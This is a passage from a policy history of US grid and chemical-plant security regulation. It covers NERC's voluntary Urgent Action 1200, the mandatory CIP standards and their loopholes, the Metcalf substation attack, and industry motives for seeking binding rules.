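| Control systems in power stations | Included if control centres dispatched the station electronically | Excluded |
| Background checks for critical staff | Before hiring or promotion, then at least every five years | New hires only, as NERC interpreted it |
| Who had to certify compliance | All market participants, every year | Control areas and reliability coordinators, in early 2004 |
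| Penalty | Loss of direct access to the market | No fines |

The comparison slightly favors FERC's version because it was only a proposal. The industry might have weakened it before it took effect, and NERC's board had already approved revisions by the time FERC held a conference on the subject.

The largest gap was in the equipment outside the control room. When NERC asked for comments on a permanent standard in July 2003, Joe Weiss, a consultant, wrote that the urgent standard had explicitly excluded power station controls and substations, although both had proved vulnerable to intruders and could affect the grid. In the same round, Bugh (2003), in *Comment Form*, wanted the permanent standard to require digital certificates for several applications that the industry shared.

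A utility with one control centre and 50 substations could meet the standard by locking the control room, vetting its new operators and installing a firewall. If a substation still had one of the modems described in 1997, an intruder could dial in and open the circuit breakers without going through the control centre. The standard also did not cover the communication links between the control centre and the substations, because it addressed only communication systems inside the security boundary.

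There was a reasonable case for starting with control centres. An intruder in a control centre might be able to operate equipment across a whole region, while one in a substation could usually affect only the lines that met there. Slammer had also just disabled two control centres. But these were reasons to cover substations second, and the urgent standard never covered them.

### The objections

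NERC's summary of the June conference call (NERC, 2003) records more than a dozen people questioning or criticising the standard. Some thought it was too demanding. Ken Skroback of Alabama Electric Cooperative said the reporting burden was too high. Barry Gee of National Grid opposed fines, and NERC's board and the drafting team agreed with him.

Others thought NERC had already conceded too much. After the May ballot, it had issued clarifications and a revised plan under which only control areas and reliability coordinators had to certify compliance in 2004. Kevin Perry of the Southwest Power Pool, a regional grid organisation, said these changes had left the standard too "watered-down" to achieve its aims. He also hoped the lack of audits would not set a precedent.

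The narrower plan treated similar companies differently. In the Northeast, a regional body often served as the control area, so many utilities with their own transmission control centres did not have to certify anything. Wayne Lewis of Progress Energy pointed out that utilities with such centres elsewhere would have to certify.

Several participants objected to the procedure. Members voted only on the text of the standard, which had not changed since May, but NERC's clarifications affected what the text meant in practice. Linda Campbell of Florida's reliability council asked how anyone would know that background checks applied only to new hires if the standard did not say so. Kathleen Goodman of New England's grid operator, where Noble also worked, asked whether the team had considered turning the standard into a white paper and moving straight to a permanent standard.

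The concessions won support. Ed Schwerdt of the north-eastern reliability council called them critical and said his organisation would reconsider its negative vote. But the standard had already reached the two-thirds it needed in the first ballot, in May, without them. NERC may have made the concessions because it feared losing votes in the second ballot, or because it wanted companies to cooperate with a rule it could not enforce.

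### Self-certification

When asked about enforcement, NERC said it would happen "via self-certification". Control areas and reliability coordinators had to declare in the first quarter of 2004 whether they complied. The other organisations named in the standard were expected to follow it but did not have to report.

Even people in the industry found the standard's status confusing. Poulsen's article called the proposal mandatory. After the blackout, the trade magazine Electric Energy Online told its readers to expect financial penalties and random spot checks, although in June NERC had ruled out fines. FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2007) described Urgent Action 1200 as voluntary. That is the most accurate description, because NERC could set a deadline for a form, but no law required a company to fill it in truthfully or to fix the problems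 it reported.

Self-certification was a weaker check than the one in the chemical industry's code, which at least had an outsider confirm that a promised fence existed. Letting each company decide which of its assets were critical weakened it further. A utility with 20 important systems could list only five, protect those and truthfully certify that it complied.

For this reason, the certifications would be weak evidence of security even if every company had reported full compliance. FERC's 2007 account describes the process but gives no results.

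Miller recalls how one company, PacifiCorp, responded. It had grown through a century of mergers, and its systems had so little in common that he struggled to apply one standard to all of them. His managers told him that NERC's rules had always been voluntary and that these would not become enforceable. They asked whether the company could do only the minimum, or do it later. This is one person's memory of one utility, about 20 years later, but the managers' reaction made financial sense as long as they expected no law.

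Companies did face some outside pressure. An executive from the New Jersey utility PSE&G said on the June call that state regulators were already asking whether and how utilities would comply. Companies that relied on those regulators to recover their costs had reason to show them that they would comply.

### The renewals of 2004 and 2005

Urgent Action 1200 was due to expire after one year, and any extension needed another vote. NERC lists renewals in 2004 and 2005. The 2004 renewal was the first cybersecurity item on NERC's list of improvements in the year since the blackout, according to OODA Loop's *Protecting power grid seen as a slow process* (2004). That renewal extended a rule that NERC had adopted before the blackout.

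The industry kept renewing the voluntary standard because the permanent standards were late. According to Electricity Forum's *Utilities Wrestle With I.T. Security Standards* (2005), they should have taken effect around August 2004, but a year later the industry was still finishing them and expected to comply in August 2006. Dave Harries, a system administrator at PacifiCorp, told Hamaker, the managing editor of *Public Utilities Fortnightly*, that "real compliance" was still a couple of years away.

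Eight CIP standards replaced Urgent Action 1200 on 1 June 2006, though they had no legal force until FERC approved them in 2008. The temporary standard, intended to last one year, had been in place for nearly three. NERC had taken it from first public draft to board approval in four months, while the permanent standards took more than three years from the first request in May 2003.

### A template with a low bar

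There is a strong case for seeing Urgent Action 1200 as a template. FERC called it the industry's first comprehensive cybersecurity standard, and the request for a permanent standard used it as the starting point. When Alan Boesch of a Nebraska utility asked the drafters to start over, they replied in NERC's *Drafting Team responses to comments received during first posting* (2003) that they had learned much from the urgent standard. Outside NERC, a May 2004 presentation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in NRC's *Commission Briefing Slides/Exhibits*, proposed requiring nuclear plants to adopt it, because a plant and the grid could each be exposed to the other's weaknesses.

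The standard was less successful as a trial run. It gave companies practice in writing policies and listing assets, and people such as Miller something to show their managers. But NERC needed independent evidence of which requirements worked, and self-certification could not provide it. Lewis had asked for a field trial before companies had to keep compliance records. NERC replied that record-keeping should not be a problem because the standard would expire in a year.

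The standard required little security, which indicated how much the industry would accept without a law. NERC's advisory group had helped draft a tougher version for FERC only a year earlier, so the experts knew how to write one. Some members wanted the standard to do more. The Southwest Power Pool voted for the final version despite Perry's criticism, and its president then asked NERC to make the permanent standard cover everyone responsible for the grid's reliability.

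By November 2003, the plan for that standard included power station controls and substation automation in its minimum list of critical assets and called for encrypting data sent over public networks. But Miller recalls that the first draft of the CIP standards was still "very control center-focused", and that the industry spent years adapting it to other kinds of equipment.

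## How the mandatory grid security standards have worked since 2008

On 18 January 2008 FERC gave legal force to the eight security standards that NERC had written to replace Urgent Action 1200. The decision, known as Order 706, let companies phase in the requirements over three years.

| Standard | What a company had to do |
|---|---|
| CIP-002 | List its critical assets and the computers and networks they depend on |
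| CIP-003 | Write a security policy and put a senior manager in charge of it |
| CIP-004 | Train staff who have access, and check their identity and criminal record |
| CIP-005 | Define an electronic boundary around the listed systems and protect the ways in |
| CIP-006 | Keep everything inside that boundary behind a physical one too |
| CIP-007 | Secure the systems inside, for example by patching software and closing unused ports |
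| CIP-008 | Respond to security incidents and report them |
| CIP-009 | Plan how to recover the listed systems |

A critical asset was a facility, such as a power station, substation or control centre, whose loss or damage would affect the grid's reliability. If a company listed none, the other seven standards did not require it to protect anything.

In its 2007 proposal, FERC said that very detailed rules would not suit an industry whose systems varied so much, and that vague rules would be hard to enforce. NERC's standards were mostly general. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the federal government's own computer security guidance, wanted FERC to treat NERC's standards as a stopgap and move to standards based on NIST's within two or three years. FERC instead approved all eight of NERC's standards and, in the same order, told NERC to revise them.

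### Wording that let companies opt out

The standards referred to companies' "reasonable business judgment". NERC's guidance explained the phrase by citing corporate law, under which courts defer to managers except in extreme cases such as fraud, bad faith or gross negligence. FERC objected that this test was about whether managers had served their shareholders. Congress had made reliability standards mandatory to prevent risks to the whole grid, and a decision can be good for a utility's shareholders while leaving its neighbours exposed.

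Many utilities replied that they only wanted flexibility. The Edison Electric Institute said the phrase let companies choose how to comply but not whether to. Tampa Electric feared that without it companies would have to buy expensive controls that added no security. FERC answered that companies could still consider cost, and that each would have to find its own solutions anyway because the requirements were so general. NERC itself agreed to drop the phrase.

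FERC also struck out wording that let a company skip certain measures if it documented "an acceptance of risk". Under CIP-007, for example, a utility could leave an unused port open on a computer if it filed a note accepting the risk. FERC called this "an uncontrolled exception from compliance", because the utility was also accepting the risk for everyone connected to it.

Associations of public utilities pointed out that a badly tested software patch can crash a control system, so installing it may be more dangerous than leaving the flaw in place. FERC accepted the point and widened a separate exception, for measures that were not technically feasible, to include measures that would be unsafe or operationally unreasonable. Companies using the exception would have to justify doing so to NERC's regional bodies, which could then see where the weaknesses were.

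### Companies that found nothing critical

These changes left a larger loophole open. Each company used its own method to identify its critical assets, and a shorter list meant less work. FERC saw the danger in 2008 and ordered NERC to set up an outside review of every list, in which the reviewer could add assets but not remove them. FERC refused to rely on ordinary audits because they would take years to reach every company.

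By the end of 2008, only 31 per cent of the separate companies that answered NERC's survey had identified a critical asset, and 23 per cent a critical cyber asset. Assante (2009), NERC's chief security officer, reported these figures in *Critical Cyber Asset Identification*, a letter to the industry. He did not find the totals surprising, since most small utilities owned nothing that needed the highest protection. He was more worried that only 29 per cent of companies that owned or ran power stations, and fewer than 63 per cent of transmission owners, had listed a critical asset. By listing none, more than a third of transmission owners were in effect saying that nothing they owned could affect the grid's reliability if it failed.

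Part of the explanation may be that engineers run the grid to survive the loss of any one major part, so each part can look dispensable. But an attacker who gets into a computer network may be able to disable many parts at once, or operate them in harmful ways. If ten 200-megawatt power stations use the same vulnerable control software, an attacker could shut down 2,000 megawatts, even though losing any one station might not matter much.

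Assante suspected that companies had started by assuming nothing was critical and then added assets to the list. He suggested that they instead assume everything was critical until they could show otherwise. He did not accuse anyone of avoiding the rules, and the survey can't show how many companies had misjudged the threat and how many wanted to save money.

That December, NERC's *CIP Compliance Process Bulletin* (2009) urged companies to recheck their lists without waiting for the next version of the standards. The deadlines for protecting any newly listed asset would run from 1 April 2010 even if the company listed it sooner, so companies no longer had a reason to delay.

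NERC eventually stopped letting companies choose which of their assets counted as critical. In February 2011 it proposed 17 fixed criteria, which FERC's *Version 4 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2012) approved. Under these criteria, for instance, any group of generators at one site with a combined capacity of at least 1,500 megawatts was critical, as were transmission facilities operating at 500 kilovolts or more. FERC concluded that companies' earlier methods "generally do not adequately identify Critical Assets".

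The number of control centres on the lists was due to rise from 425 to 553, or 74 per cent of all control centres. These figures imply that when companies chose what to list, they left out more than 40 per cent of control centres, the places where an intruder could do the most damage.

Hydro-Québec objected that the criteria measured size and voltage rather than importance to the grid. The criticism was fair, since a 1,490-megawatt plant is hardly less important than a 1,500-megawatt one. The criteria also covered only computer systems that could affect 1,500 megawatts within 15 minutes, so a plant with four 500-megawatt units could escape the rules by giving each unit separate controls. Separating the controls would also have some security benefit, because an intruder would have to break into several systems instead of one. The main advantage of fixed criteria was that an auditor could check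 them.

These criteria never took effect, because NERC had a fifth version of the standards ready before companies had to comply with the fourth. FERC's *Version 5 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2013) approved the new version and let companies skip the fourth. Companies now had to rate every computer system that could quickly affect the main grid as high, medium or low impact. Large control centres were high impact. Other control centres and the more important power stations and substations were medium, and everything else was low. FERC had ordered a review of NIST's guidance in 2008, and NERC took the idea of these ratings from that review, so the federal approach influenced the standards, though much later than NIST had wanted.

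Companies had until April 2016 to comply for high- and medium-impact systems and until April 2017 for low-impact ones, according to the National Law Review (2013). The old rules stayed in force in the meantime, so even on that timetable, companies would keep choosing their own critical assets for more than eight years after Order 706.

The low-impact category brought many more systems under the standards, but at first their owners had to do little. FERC complained that the standards included no specific controls for these systems and no objective way to judge whether a company had done enough, and it ordered NERC to fix this. It also ordered protections for laptops and memory sticks that staff connect only briefly, which the new definitions left out.

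In the same order, FERC rejected another attempt at flexibility. In 17 requirements, NERC had written that companies should "identify, assess, and correct" their own failings, so that a company with a good system for catching mistakes would not be punished for each one. FERC supported the aim but thought the wording was too vague to distinguish a good system from a bad one. It told NERC to remove the wording or propose something clearer.

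### The attack on the Metcalf substation

The first eight standards protected computers and did not require a fence or wall around a transformer. Utilities had followed voluntary physical security practices for at least 15 years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Physical Security of the U.S. Power Grid*, but these were mainly meant to stop vandals and copper thieves.

In April 2013 attackers fired rifles at a substation in Metcalf, California, for nearly 19 minutes. They knocked out 17 large transformers and caused more than $15 million in damage, according to *Utility Attacks* (2014), an article from ASIS, an association of security professionals. High-voltage transformers make up less than 3 per cent of the transformers in US substations but carry 60 to 70 per cent of the country's electricity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Physical Security of the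 U.S. Power Grid* (2014).

On 7 March 2014, 11 months after the attack, FERC ordered NERC to write a physical security standard. NERC submitted one 77 days later, and FERC approved it that November. Binding rules on winter weather, by contrast, took a decade. Pressure from Congress for stronger standards, along with pending bills to increase federal authority over grid security, probably helped speed up the physical security standard.

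The Congressional Research Service's *NERC Standards for Bulk Power Physical Security* (2018) describes how the standard, CIP-014, works:

1. The owner of large transmission substations works out which ones could cause instability or a cascading blackout if attackers disabled them.
2. An independent third party verifies that list.
3. If another company operates a listed site, the owner has to tell it.
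4. The owner or operator assesses the threats to each listed site and its weak points.
5. It writes a security plan and carries it out.
6. An independent third party reviews the assessment and the plan.

NERC had learned from the cyber standards. Owners again decided which of their sites were critical, but this time an outsider checked the list from the start. An outsider also reviewed the security plan, which the chemical industry's 2002 code had left to the company. NERC looked closely at companies that had listed an unusually high or low share of their substations.

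The standard was written quickly, but conditions at substations changed more slowly. Companies had until November 2016, three and a half years after the attack, to complete the last steps, and their plans could include construction that took years longer. Southern California Edison, for example, proposed to upgrade eight substations a year until 2020.

By February 2018 NERC had audited about 45 per cent of the companies with critical substations and found 19 cases of non-compliance but no major failures. Eight cases posed minimal or moderate risk, two of them serious enough for a fine, and NERC was still reviewing the other 11. This is encouraging, but in 2015 and 2016 NERC mainly checked whether companies had identified the right substations, and it began to focus more on the quality of their security plans only in 2017. Companies had also not yet put many of the planned measures in place,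 so the audits could provide little evidence of whether new walls and cameras would stop an attacker.

CIP-014 also leaves out most smaller substations, because it covers nothing below 200 kilovolts. In September 2016, a rifle attack on a 69-kilovolt substation in Utah reportedly cut off power to 13,000 customers for up to eight hours. Substations attacked in late 2022 in Moore County, North Carolina, and around Tacoma, Washington, had little physical security, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023). The limit follows from the law's purpose, which is to protect the main grid from spreading failures rather than to prevent local outages.

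### Fines and secrecy

A company that breaks a CIP standard faces the same penalties as one that lets trees grow into its power lines. The best-known case is probably a fine of about $10 million against the utility Duke, which a consultant recalled in an interview for Sahin, Sahin and colleagues' *The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations*. That equals a fifth of all the penalties NERC's programme had imposed, for every kind of violation, by the end of 2016. The consultant did not know whether the fine was too large or too small but said it "definitely got the industry's attention".

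That effect depends on other companies hearing about the case, but publicising a security violation can also help attackers. If a notice names a utility that has failed to patch its control systems, attackers could use it to choose a target. The Congressional Research Service explains that NERC does not publish the detailed results of its physical security audits for this reason.

When the names of companies that broke the rules are secret, customers and state regulators can't press them to improve, and outsiders can't tell whether NERC is being lenient. Naming a company also poses less danger to the grid once it has fixed the problem. There is a reasonable case for keeping technical details secret permanently but the company's name only until the repair is complete, unless the name itself would help an attacker.

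### What people who work with the standards say

Sahin and colleagues interviewed 22 people in the United States between May and July 2024 and published their results in October 2025. Each interviewee had written the standards, applied them at a utility, audited companies or advised them, and many had done several of these jobs. They averaged 15 years' experience with the standards. The interviews lasted about an hour, and two researchers independently sorted the answers into themes.

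Nineteen of the 22 people in the sample had worked on applying the standards and only eight had been auditors, so the results lean towards the regulated companies' view. The researchers found people through LinkedIn, industry mailing lists and personal contacts, and asked mainly about problems. The numbers below are counts of how many people raised a point, not poll results.

All 22 nevertheless said the standards gave the industry a baseline of security. Seventeen considered fines essential to make companies comply, and 12 thought the existing penalties were too weak a deterrent.

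Their main complaint was the paperwork. Everyone said preparing for an audit took a great deal of time, and one consultant knew of a company that spent about 2,000 hours gathering evidence, roughly a year's work for one person. Sixteen said some utilities took staff away from operations and maintenance to prepare for audits, and ten thought the effort outweighed the security it produced. Some companies also held mock audits or hired consultants to coach their staff.

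Companies prepare so carefully partly because small mistakes count as violations. For example, utilities have to check for new security patches every 35 days. If a company had to make 10,000 such checks a year and completed 99.9 per cent on time, it would still have to report ten violations. Fourteen interviewees described this zero tolerance as a burden. NERC had tried to relax it in 2013 with the wording that FERC found too vague.

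Audits caused friction for other reasons. Sixteen interviewees said that some auditors came from office computing and did not understand the equipment that runs a power grid. An office computer can usually restart after an update, but a control system at a power station may have to run continuously. Others described auditors who seemed more interested in finding fault with companies than in helping them. Eight said that mistrust of the authorities made utilities reluctant to report incidents. This is a more serious problem, because a warning from one utility might protect the others.

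The interviewees disagreed about how detailed the rules should be. Nineteen called most of the standards very prescriptive, and 16 said detailed rules could become outdated and even harmful. The password rule, for example, requires a mixture of character types, which can rule out the longer, simpler passphrases that many security experts now prefer. Newer standards tend to set a goal and leave the method to the company, but 14 interviewees said this made compliance hard for utilities. Small utilities in particular wanted NERC to tell them exactly what to do.

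### Slow revision and the newest rules

Seventeen of the people Sahin and colleagues interviewed said that NERC's need for broad agreement slowed revisions. A drafter and consultant estimated that a standard could take two to four years to come into force, by which time the technology might have changed. The drafters are volunteers with other jobs, and meetings are hard to arrange when 20 people have to attend.

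Some of the delay has a good reason. A utility employee who had worked on drafts of the standards gave the example of the small generators that restart the grid after a total blackout. If a new security rule made them too expensive to run, the grid would become less reliable.

Other delays have less to do with engineering. One drafter said that people from small utilities joined drafting teams just to keep low-impact systems out of new standards. This may help explain why protecting those systems has remained difficult, though FERC ordered better protection for them in 2013. A single low-impact site may not matter much, but the 2009 warning about simultaneous attacks applies to these sites too.

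By 2025 there were 14 CIP standards. The latest, CIP-015, requires companies to monitor traffic inside their protected networks. The original standards concentrated on guarding the boundary, so an intruder who got past it might go unnoticed. FERC ordered CIP-015, and eight interviewees said NERC had written it in about a year, which shows that the process can move faster under pressure. One of them worried that the drafters had not understood how much work it would create. Another pointed out that companies had to look for "anomalous traffic" without an agreed definition of the term.

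The rules on suppliers are also changing. A utility with excellent defences can still buy equipment or software that someone has tampered with. An existing standard, CIP-013, requires a plan for managing this risk but specifies little about what the plan should contain, and one interviewee said NERC was finding that many utilities had not put theirs into practice. FERC's *Supply Chain Risk Management Reliability Standards Revisions* (2025), issued that September, concluded that gaps remained and gave NERC until March 2027 to submit new or revised standards. FERC must approve them before companies have to comply.

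### Whether compliance displaces security

Critics say the standards take skilled people away from protecting the grid to collect screenshots and spreadsheets. The interviews support this, at least for some companies. At a utility with two security specialists, 2,000 hours of audit preparation would use up half their combined working hours for the year.

Defenders of the rules reply that many utilities would have fewer specialists without them. Evidence from physical security gives this some support. Xcel Energy increased the staff under its chief security officer from 47 to 63 between 2014 and 2017, and told its regulators that it had previously lacked the people it needed. The Western Area Power Administration, a federal agency that runs transmission lines, nearly tripled its spending on physical security between 2013 and 2017. Several large utilities gave their head of security a senior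 position for the first time.

The Congressional Research Service, which collected these examples, warned that it was unclear whether companies had acted because of the binding standard or because the Metcalf attack had frightened them. The Western Area Power Administration began to reorganise its security in 2013, before FERC had ordered the standard, and Dominion Energy said it had built up its programme in response to the attack. In addition, no survey covered the whole industry, and companies that had changed little were less likely to say so publicly.

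Earlier experience strengthens the defenders' case. Miller described PacifiCorp as reluctant under the voluntary standard, and in NERC's 2009 survey, most companies that owned or ran power stations listed nothing as critical, even though the rules were by then law. It seems unlikely that utilities like these would have used the time they now spend on audits to improve security.

The critics are more convincing about how the rules work in practice. Twelve of the people Sahin and colleagues interviewed saw promise in focusing audits on the systems whose failure would do the most harm, and 14 wanted less frequent audits for companies with good records. Either change would leave more time for security work. But auditors would then have to judge which mistakes matter, and interviewees doubted that all auditors knew enough about the grid to do so.

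## Why chemical makers and utilities asked for binding rules

The ACC and NERC each ran a voluntary system and then lobbied Congress for a law with inspectors and fines. Both said their main reason was that voluntary rules could not bind everyone. Other motives fit the record, though some fit one industry much better than the other.

### Which laws the ACC wanted

In November 2001 Frederick L. Webber, the ACC's president, told a Senate subcommittee that Corzine's first bill duplicated existing law and covered far too much. The bill included petroleum in every form, so parts of it could apply to anyone driving a car, according to *Statement of Frederick L. Webber*. Webber said it also seemed to hold owners responsible for releases that terrorists caused, which would make it "a crime to be a victim of a crime".

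Corzine revised the bill, but the ACC still led more than two dozen trade associations against it in the summer of 2002. The ACC claimed that its own code would produce tighter security than the bill, according to Common Cause's *Chemical Reaction* (2003). Common Cause, a campaign group critical of the industry's political donations, calculated that the ACC had spent $30.2 million on lobbying since 1996. That figure covers all the ACC's lobbying, not just its campaign against this bill.

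Within months the ACC was asking for a law. Martin Durbin, its managing director for security, told senators in July 2005 that it had been doing so for more than two and a half years, which puts the start around the end of 2002 (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 109-382*, 2005). Members had only just reached the deadline for assessing their riskiest sites, so the ACC can't have learned much by then about whether its code worked. But Ridge and Whitman had publicly called for binding rules, Congress had created DHS, and the Republicans had won the Senate. These events made a law look more likely and gave the ACC more reason to expect one it could accept.

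From then on, the American Chemistry Council's (ACC) demands stayed fairly stable. Bulk Transporter's *ACC backs chemical security legislation* (2005) lists the main ones: national standards, compulsory assessments and security plans, and power for the Department of Homeland Security to inspect and enforce. The ACC's support for a particular bill depended on what else the bill contained.

| Date | Proposal | ACC's position |
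|---|---|---|
| November 2001 | Corzine's first bill | Wanted major changes |
| Summer 2002 | Corzine's revised bill | Opposed, especially the EPA's role and the rules on safer technology |
| March 2003 | Republican drafts | Supported DHS as regulator |
| December 2005 | Collins–Lieberman bill | Welcomed, before reviewing the text |
| June 2006 | H.R. 5695 in the House | Welcomed, but wanted stronger preemption and penalties for leaking plants' secrets |

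In its December 2005 statement, reproduced in SecurityInfoWatch's *American Chemistry Council Addresses Proposed Security Legislation* (2005), the ACC called for a "tough" federal law and attacked "extraneous environmental provisions". It seems to have meant both. It accepted federal inspections and penalties but wanted companies to keep control of their chemicals and processes.

### NERC's case and its allies

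NERC's general counsel, David Cook, argued for mandatory grid rules before a Senate committee in June 2001. In *Prepared Testimony of David N. Cook* (2001), he said the voluntary system had worked very well for more than thirty years, but violations were becoming more frequent and more serious. The previous summer, some operators had left equipment loaded above known safe limits for long periods. Some companies had decided that breaking the rules cost them less than following them. Others were "leaning on" the network, or taking power from it improperly, which caused flows operators had not planned for.

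Kelly (2001), testifying for FERC, agreed that changes in the industry had increased both the incentive to break NERC's rules and the number of violations. Both witnesses had a stake in the law, since their organisations stood to gain powers from it.

Cook listed 13 supporters, including the utilities' associations, state utility regulators and the state officials who represent consumers in electricity cases. The consumer advocates' support is the most persuasive, because the people they represent would end up paying much of the cost.

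The independent generators' association, the group of large industrial customers and Enron supported the 1999 draft but were missing from the list. They may have trusted a body founded by utilities less than the utilities did, or the list may have been incomplete.

NERC itself had much to gain. First and Faugust write that it redesigned itself partly to win "exclusive designation" as the national reliability body, and it led the drafting of the law creating that role. The law gave the chosen body power to fine companies and provided for fees shared among electricity users. In testimony to Congress in March 2026, NERC described itself as a "regulatory authority" (Robb, 2026).

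Cook argued that Congress could not simply give the job to FERC, because FERC had limited jurisdiction, the grid crossed national borders, and the work took technical expertise. These were good reasons, and they all favoured NERC. But NERC also had to accept a federal supervisor that could reject its standards and overturn its fines, which was a lot to concede if it only wanted to protect its position.

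### Binding competitors

Suppose a company sells 100,000 tonnes of a common chemical a year at $1,000 a tonne. Each tonne costs $950 to make, so its profit is $5 million a year. The company then decides to spend $1 million a year, or 1 per cent of its revenue, on security.

| Who pays for security | Price per tonne | Tonnes sold | Company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $1,000 | 100,000 | $5.0 million |
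| Only this company, which keeps its price | $1,000 | 100,000 | $4.0 million |
| Only this company, which raises its price by 1 per cent | $1,010 | 90,000 | $4.4 million |
| Every company, and all raise prices by 1 per cent | $1,010 | 100,000 | $5.0 million |

In the third row, the company loses a tenth of its sales to rivals that have not raised their prices. In the fourth row, buyers have no cheaper supplier, so the company recovers its sales and profit, and its customers pay for the security. This assumes that customers don't buy less or import the chemical instead. Such a company might willingly spend the money if a law made its rivals do the same.

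The same law can hurt a smaller rival. If a plant that sells 20,000 tonnes also needs $1 million of guards and cameras, its profit falls from $1 million to $200,000, even at the higher price. So a large company could support a rule to stop losing sales to firms that spend nothing on security, or to burden smaller firms, which must spread the cost over fewer tonnes.

ISHN's *Chemical manufacturers call for tougher security steps* (2005) gave a level playing field as the ACC's first reason for wanting a law. When Susan Collins asked Durbin about this, he said competitive disadvantage was "certainly a consideration" but called protecting a critical industry the "primary drive". Representative Loretta Sanchez asked him much the same question at a House hearing in June 2006, and he again put protecting critical infrastructure first.

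The figures partly support his answer. ACC members had spent about $2 billion on security in nearly four years, or about $500 million a year. Durbin put the industry's sales at $460 billion, so the cost was roughly 0.1 per cent of sales, a tenth of the figure in the example. The true share for members was somewhat higher, because the sales total included other companies. ACC members also produced about 90 per cent of the country's basic industrial chemicals, so few other American producers could undercut them on these. Many sites outside the code belonged to users of chemicals, such as water works. A federal law could not bind foreign producers, and Senator George Voinovich was warning at the time that high gas prices had turned the United States into an importer of chemicals.

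The ACC's members may have had more to fear from sharing a reputation with careless companies than from losing sales to them. An attack on one company's badly guarded warehouse would frighten people living near other companies' chemical plants too.

Free riding was a more immediate problem on the grid, where Cook's examples suggest that some companies were already profiting from breaking the rules.

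### One federal rule instead of many

Companies that operate in several states had a practical reason to want a single rule, and so did some that operate in only one. Matthew Barmasse of ISOCHEM, a small chemical maker in western New York, told senators that his company could have to spend a lot more time and money if state and federal programmes were very different.

In mid-2005, though, the states did not yet require much of chemical makers. The ACC had supported security laws in Maryland and New York, according to *Testimony of Martin J. Durbin* (Durbin, 2005). Maryland's law mirrored the ACC's own code, and Baltimore accepted the code as a way to comply with a city ordinance. Michael Balboni, a New York state senator, told the House hearing that he had wanted penalties but could not get them through the legislature.

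New Jersey's tougher rules of November 2005 made the worry more concrete. At a hearing the following June, the ACC asked Congress to override any state requirement that was not "substantively the same as" the federal one. P.J. Crowley of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, said at the same hearing that federal law should set a minimum and let states go further.

Congress first left open whether federal rules would preempt state ones, then in 2007 protected most of the stricter state rules. The ACC wanted preemption but continued to support the federal programme anyway.

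### Heading off a stricter bill

The ACC's change of position in late 2002 fits this motive well. It had just fought a bill that would have put the EPA in charge and made safer technology part of every plan. A law on the ACC's terms would make a similar bill less likely. In 2006, Durbin praised a clause in H.R. 5695 that would have stopped the government from rejecting a plan for lacking a specific measure.

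Corzine's bill had little chance in a Republican Senate, so from 2003 the ACC could have avoided it without asking for binding rules. But chemical plants last for decades, and the Senate majority could change in that time. The Democrats won both chambers a month after President Bush signed Section 550.

Cook told the Senate that the industry had formed NERC, a voluntary body, in response to the threat of a reliability bill in the 1960s. By 1999, though, no stricter bill was close to passing, and the utilities were helping to write the law.

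### Liability and blame

Webber's complaint about criminalising victims shows that liability worried the ACC in 2001. Companies also wanted a limit on what the public could expect of them. Speaking for DuPont, Turner (2005) said in *Testimony of Beth Turner* that companies should guard against reasonable threats but could not fully defend themselves against "military-style assaults", and that this defence was the government's job. A company that meets a federal standard can point to it after an attack.

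There is less evidence that companies sought legal immunity through these laws. Durbin's detailed list of what a chemical law should contain did not include a cap on damages. Crowley, a critic of the industry's position on safer chemicals, suggested caps as a reward for plants that switched to them.

A law could also help with public criticism. News stories about poor security at individual plants embarrassed the whole industry, but they also gave the ACC an argument for regulating every chemical company. When Senator Joseph Lieberman asked Durbin about reporters who had walked into one plant and driven close to another, Durbin called such access to sensitive areas unacceptable and said it showed why the ACC wanted national standards.

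### Recovering the cost

Cook told the Senate that the rate mechanisms utilities had used to recover the cost of reliable operation had disappeared or become inadequate. A binding rule could help, because a utility can more easily persuade its regulator to let it charge customers for something the law requires.

This was one of seven reasons he gave, and it can't explain why the whole coalition supported the law. City utilities and rural cooperatives generally set their own rates, yet their associations supported it too. Section 215 did not guarantee that companies would recover their costs, and FERC later treated cost recovery as a separate matter when it approved the winter rules.

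Chemical makers have no regulator that sets their prices. Some wanted taxpayers to help with security costs. Industry officials told GAO in its 2006 review that these costs burdened smaller companies most and that grants or tax incentives would help, but Section 550 provided neither.

### Things only the government has

Companies can put up fences themselves, but they depend on the government for intelligence about terrorists and for searches of its watchlist. In 2001 Webber asked for better threat information, along with exemptions from antitrust and freedom of information laws so that companies could share sensitive details. In 2005 Bob Slaughter of the refiners' association asked for companies to have access to government databases when checking job applicants.

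Access to intelligence alone was a poor reason for companies to want regulation, because they already received some without it. The ACC ran a free information-sharing centre with almost 600 participants, who received daily reports from DHS. Barmasse said the information flowed very well. Slaughter even feared that companies would share less with DHS once it became their regulator.

The watchlist is a better example, since companies lost their checks through CISA when CFATS lapsed. The American Chemistry Council's *National Chemical Security Program Vital to Combating Terrorism* (2024) reports a survey of members from that January, six months after the lapse:

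- 96 per cent wanted Congress to restore CFATS.
- 75 per cent said watchlist checks had been important to security at their regulated sites, and 56 per cent had no adequate alternative.
- 92 per cent said DHS inspections had helped them design or improve their security plans.
- 56 per cent would not support state programmes as a substitute.

One company said that it could hire a private firm to inspect its sites, but that insurers gave private inspections less weight than government ones. The company valued government inspections partly because outsiders believed them.

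The ACC ran this survey while lobbying for the policy that respondents favoured. Only 79 companies took part, 62 of which had sites under CFATS. Those 62 owned 355 regulated sites, about 11 per cent of the total, so the survey is weak evidence about the owners of the other 89 per cent. The ACC also overstated the finding on state rules. Its summary said that 56 per cent wanted federal regulation instead of a patchwork of state programmes, but that figure is the share of companies that said they would not support state programmes if CFATS did not return. The other 44 per cent said they would support them or did not rule it out.

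The survey also doesn't show why companies wanted a law twenty years earlier. By 2024 most of the respondents had already paid for the fences and cameras they needed to comply, which made the rules easier to support.

### Those who did not want rules

In 2002 the National Propane Gas Association called Corzine's chemical security bill "Stalinesque". The American Farm Bureau Federation also opposed it, and its representative said of the EPA, "you give them an inch, they take 10,000 miles". The Center for Effective Government noted that the Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, signed the industry letter against the bill too, even though the institute was on Cook's list of supporters of binding rules for the grid.

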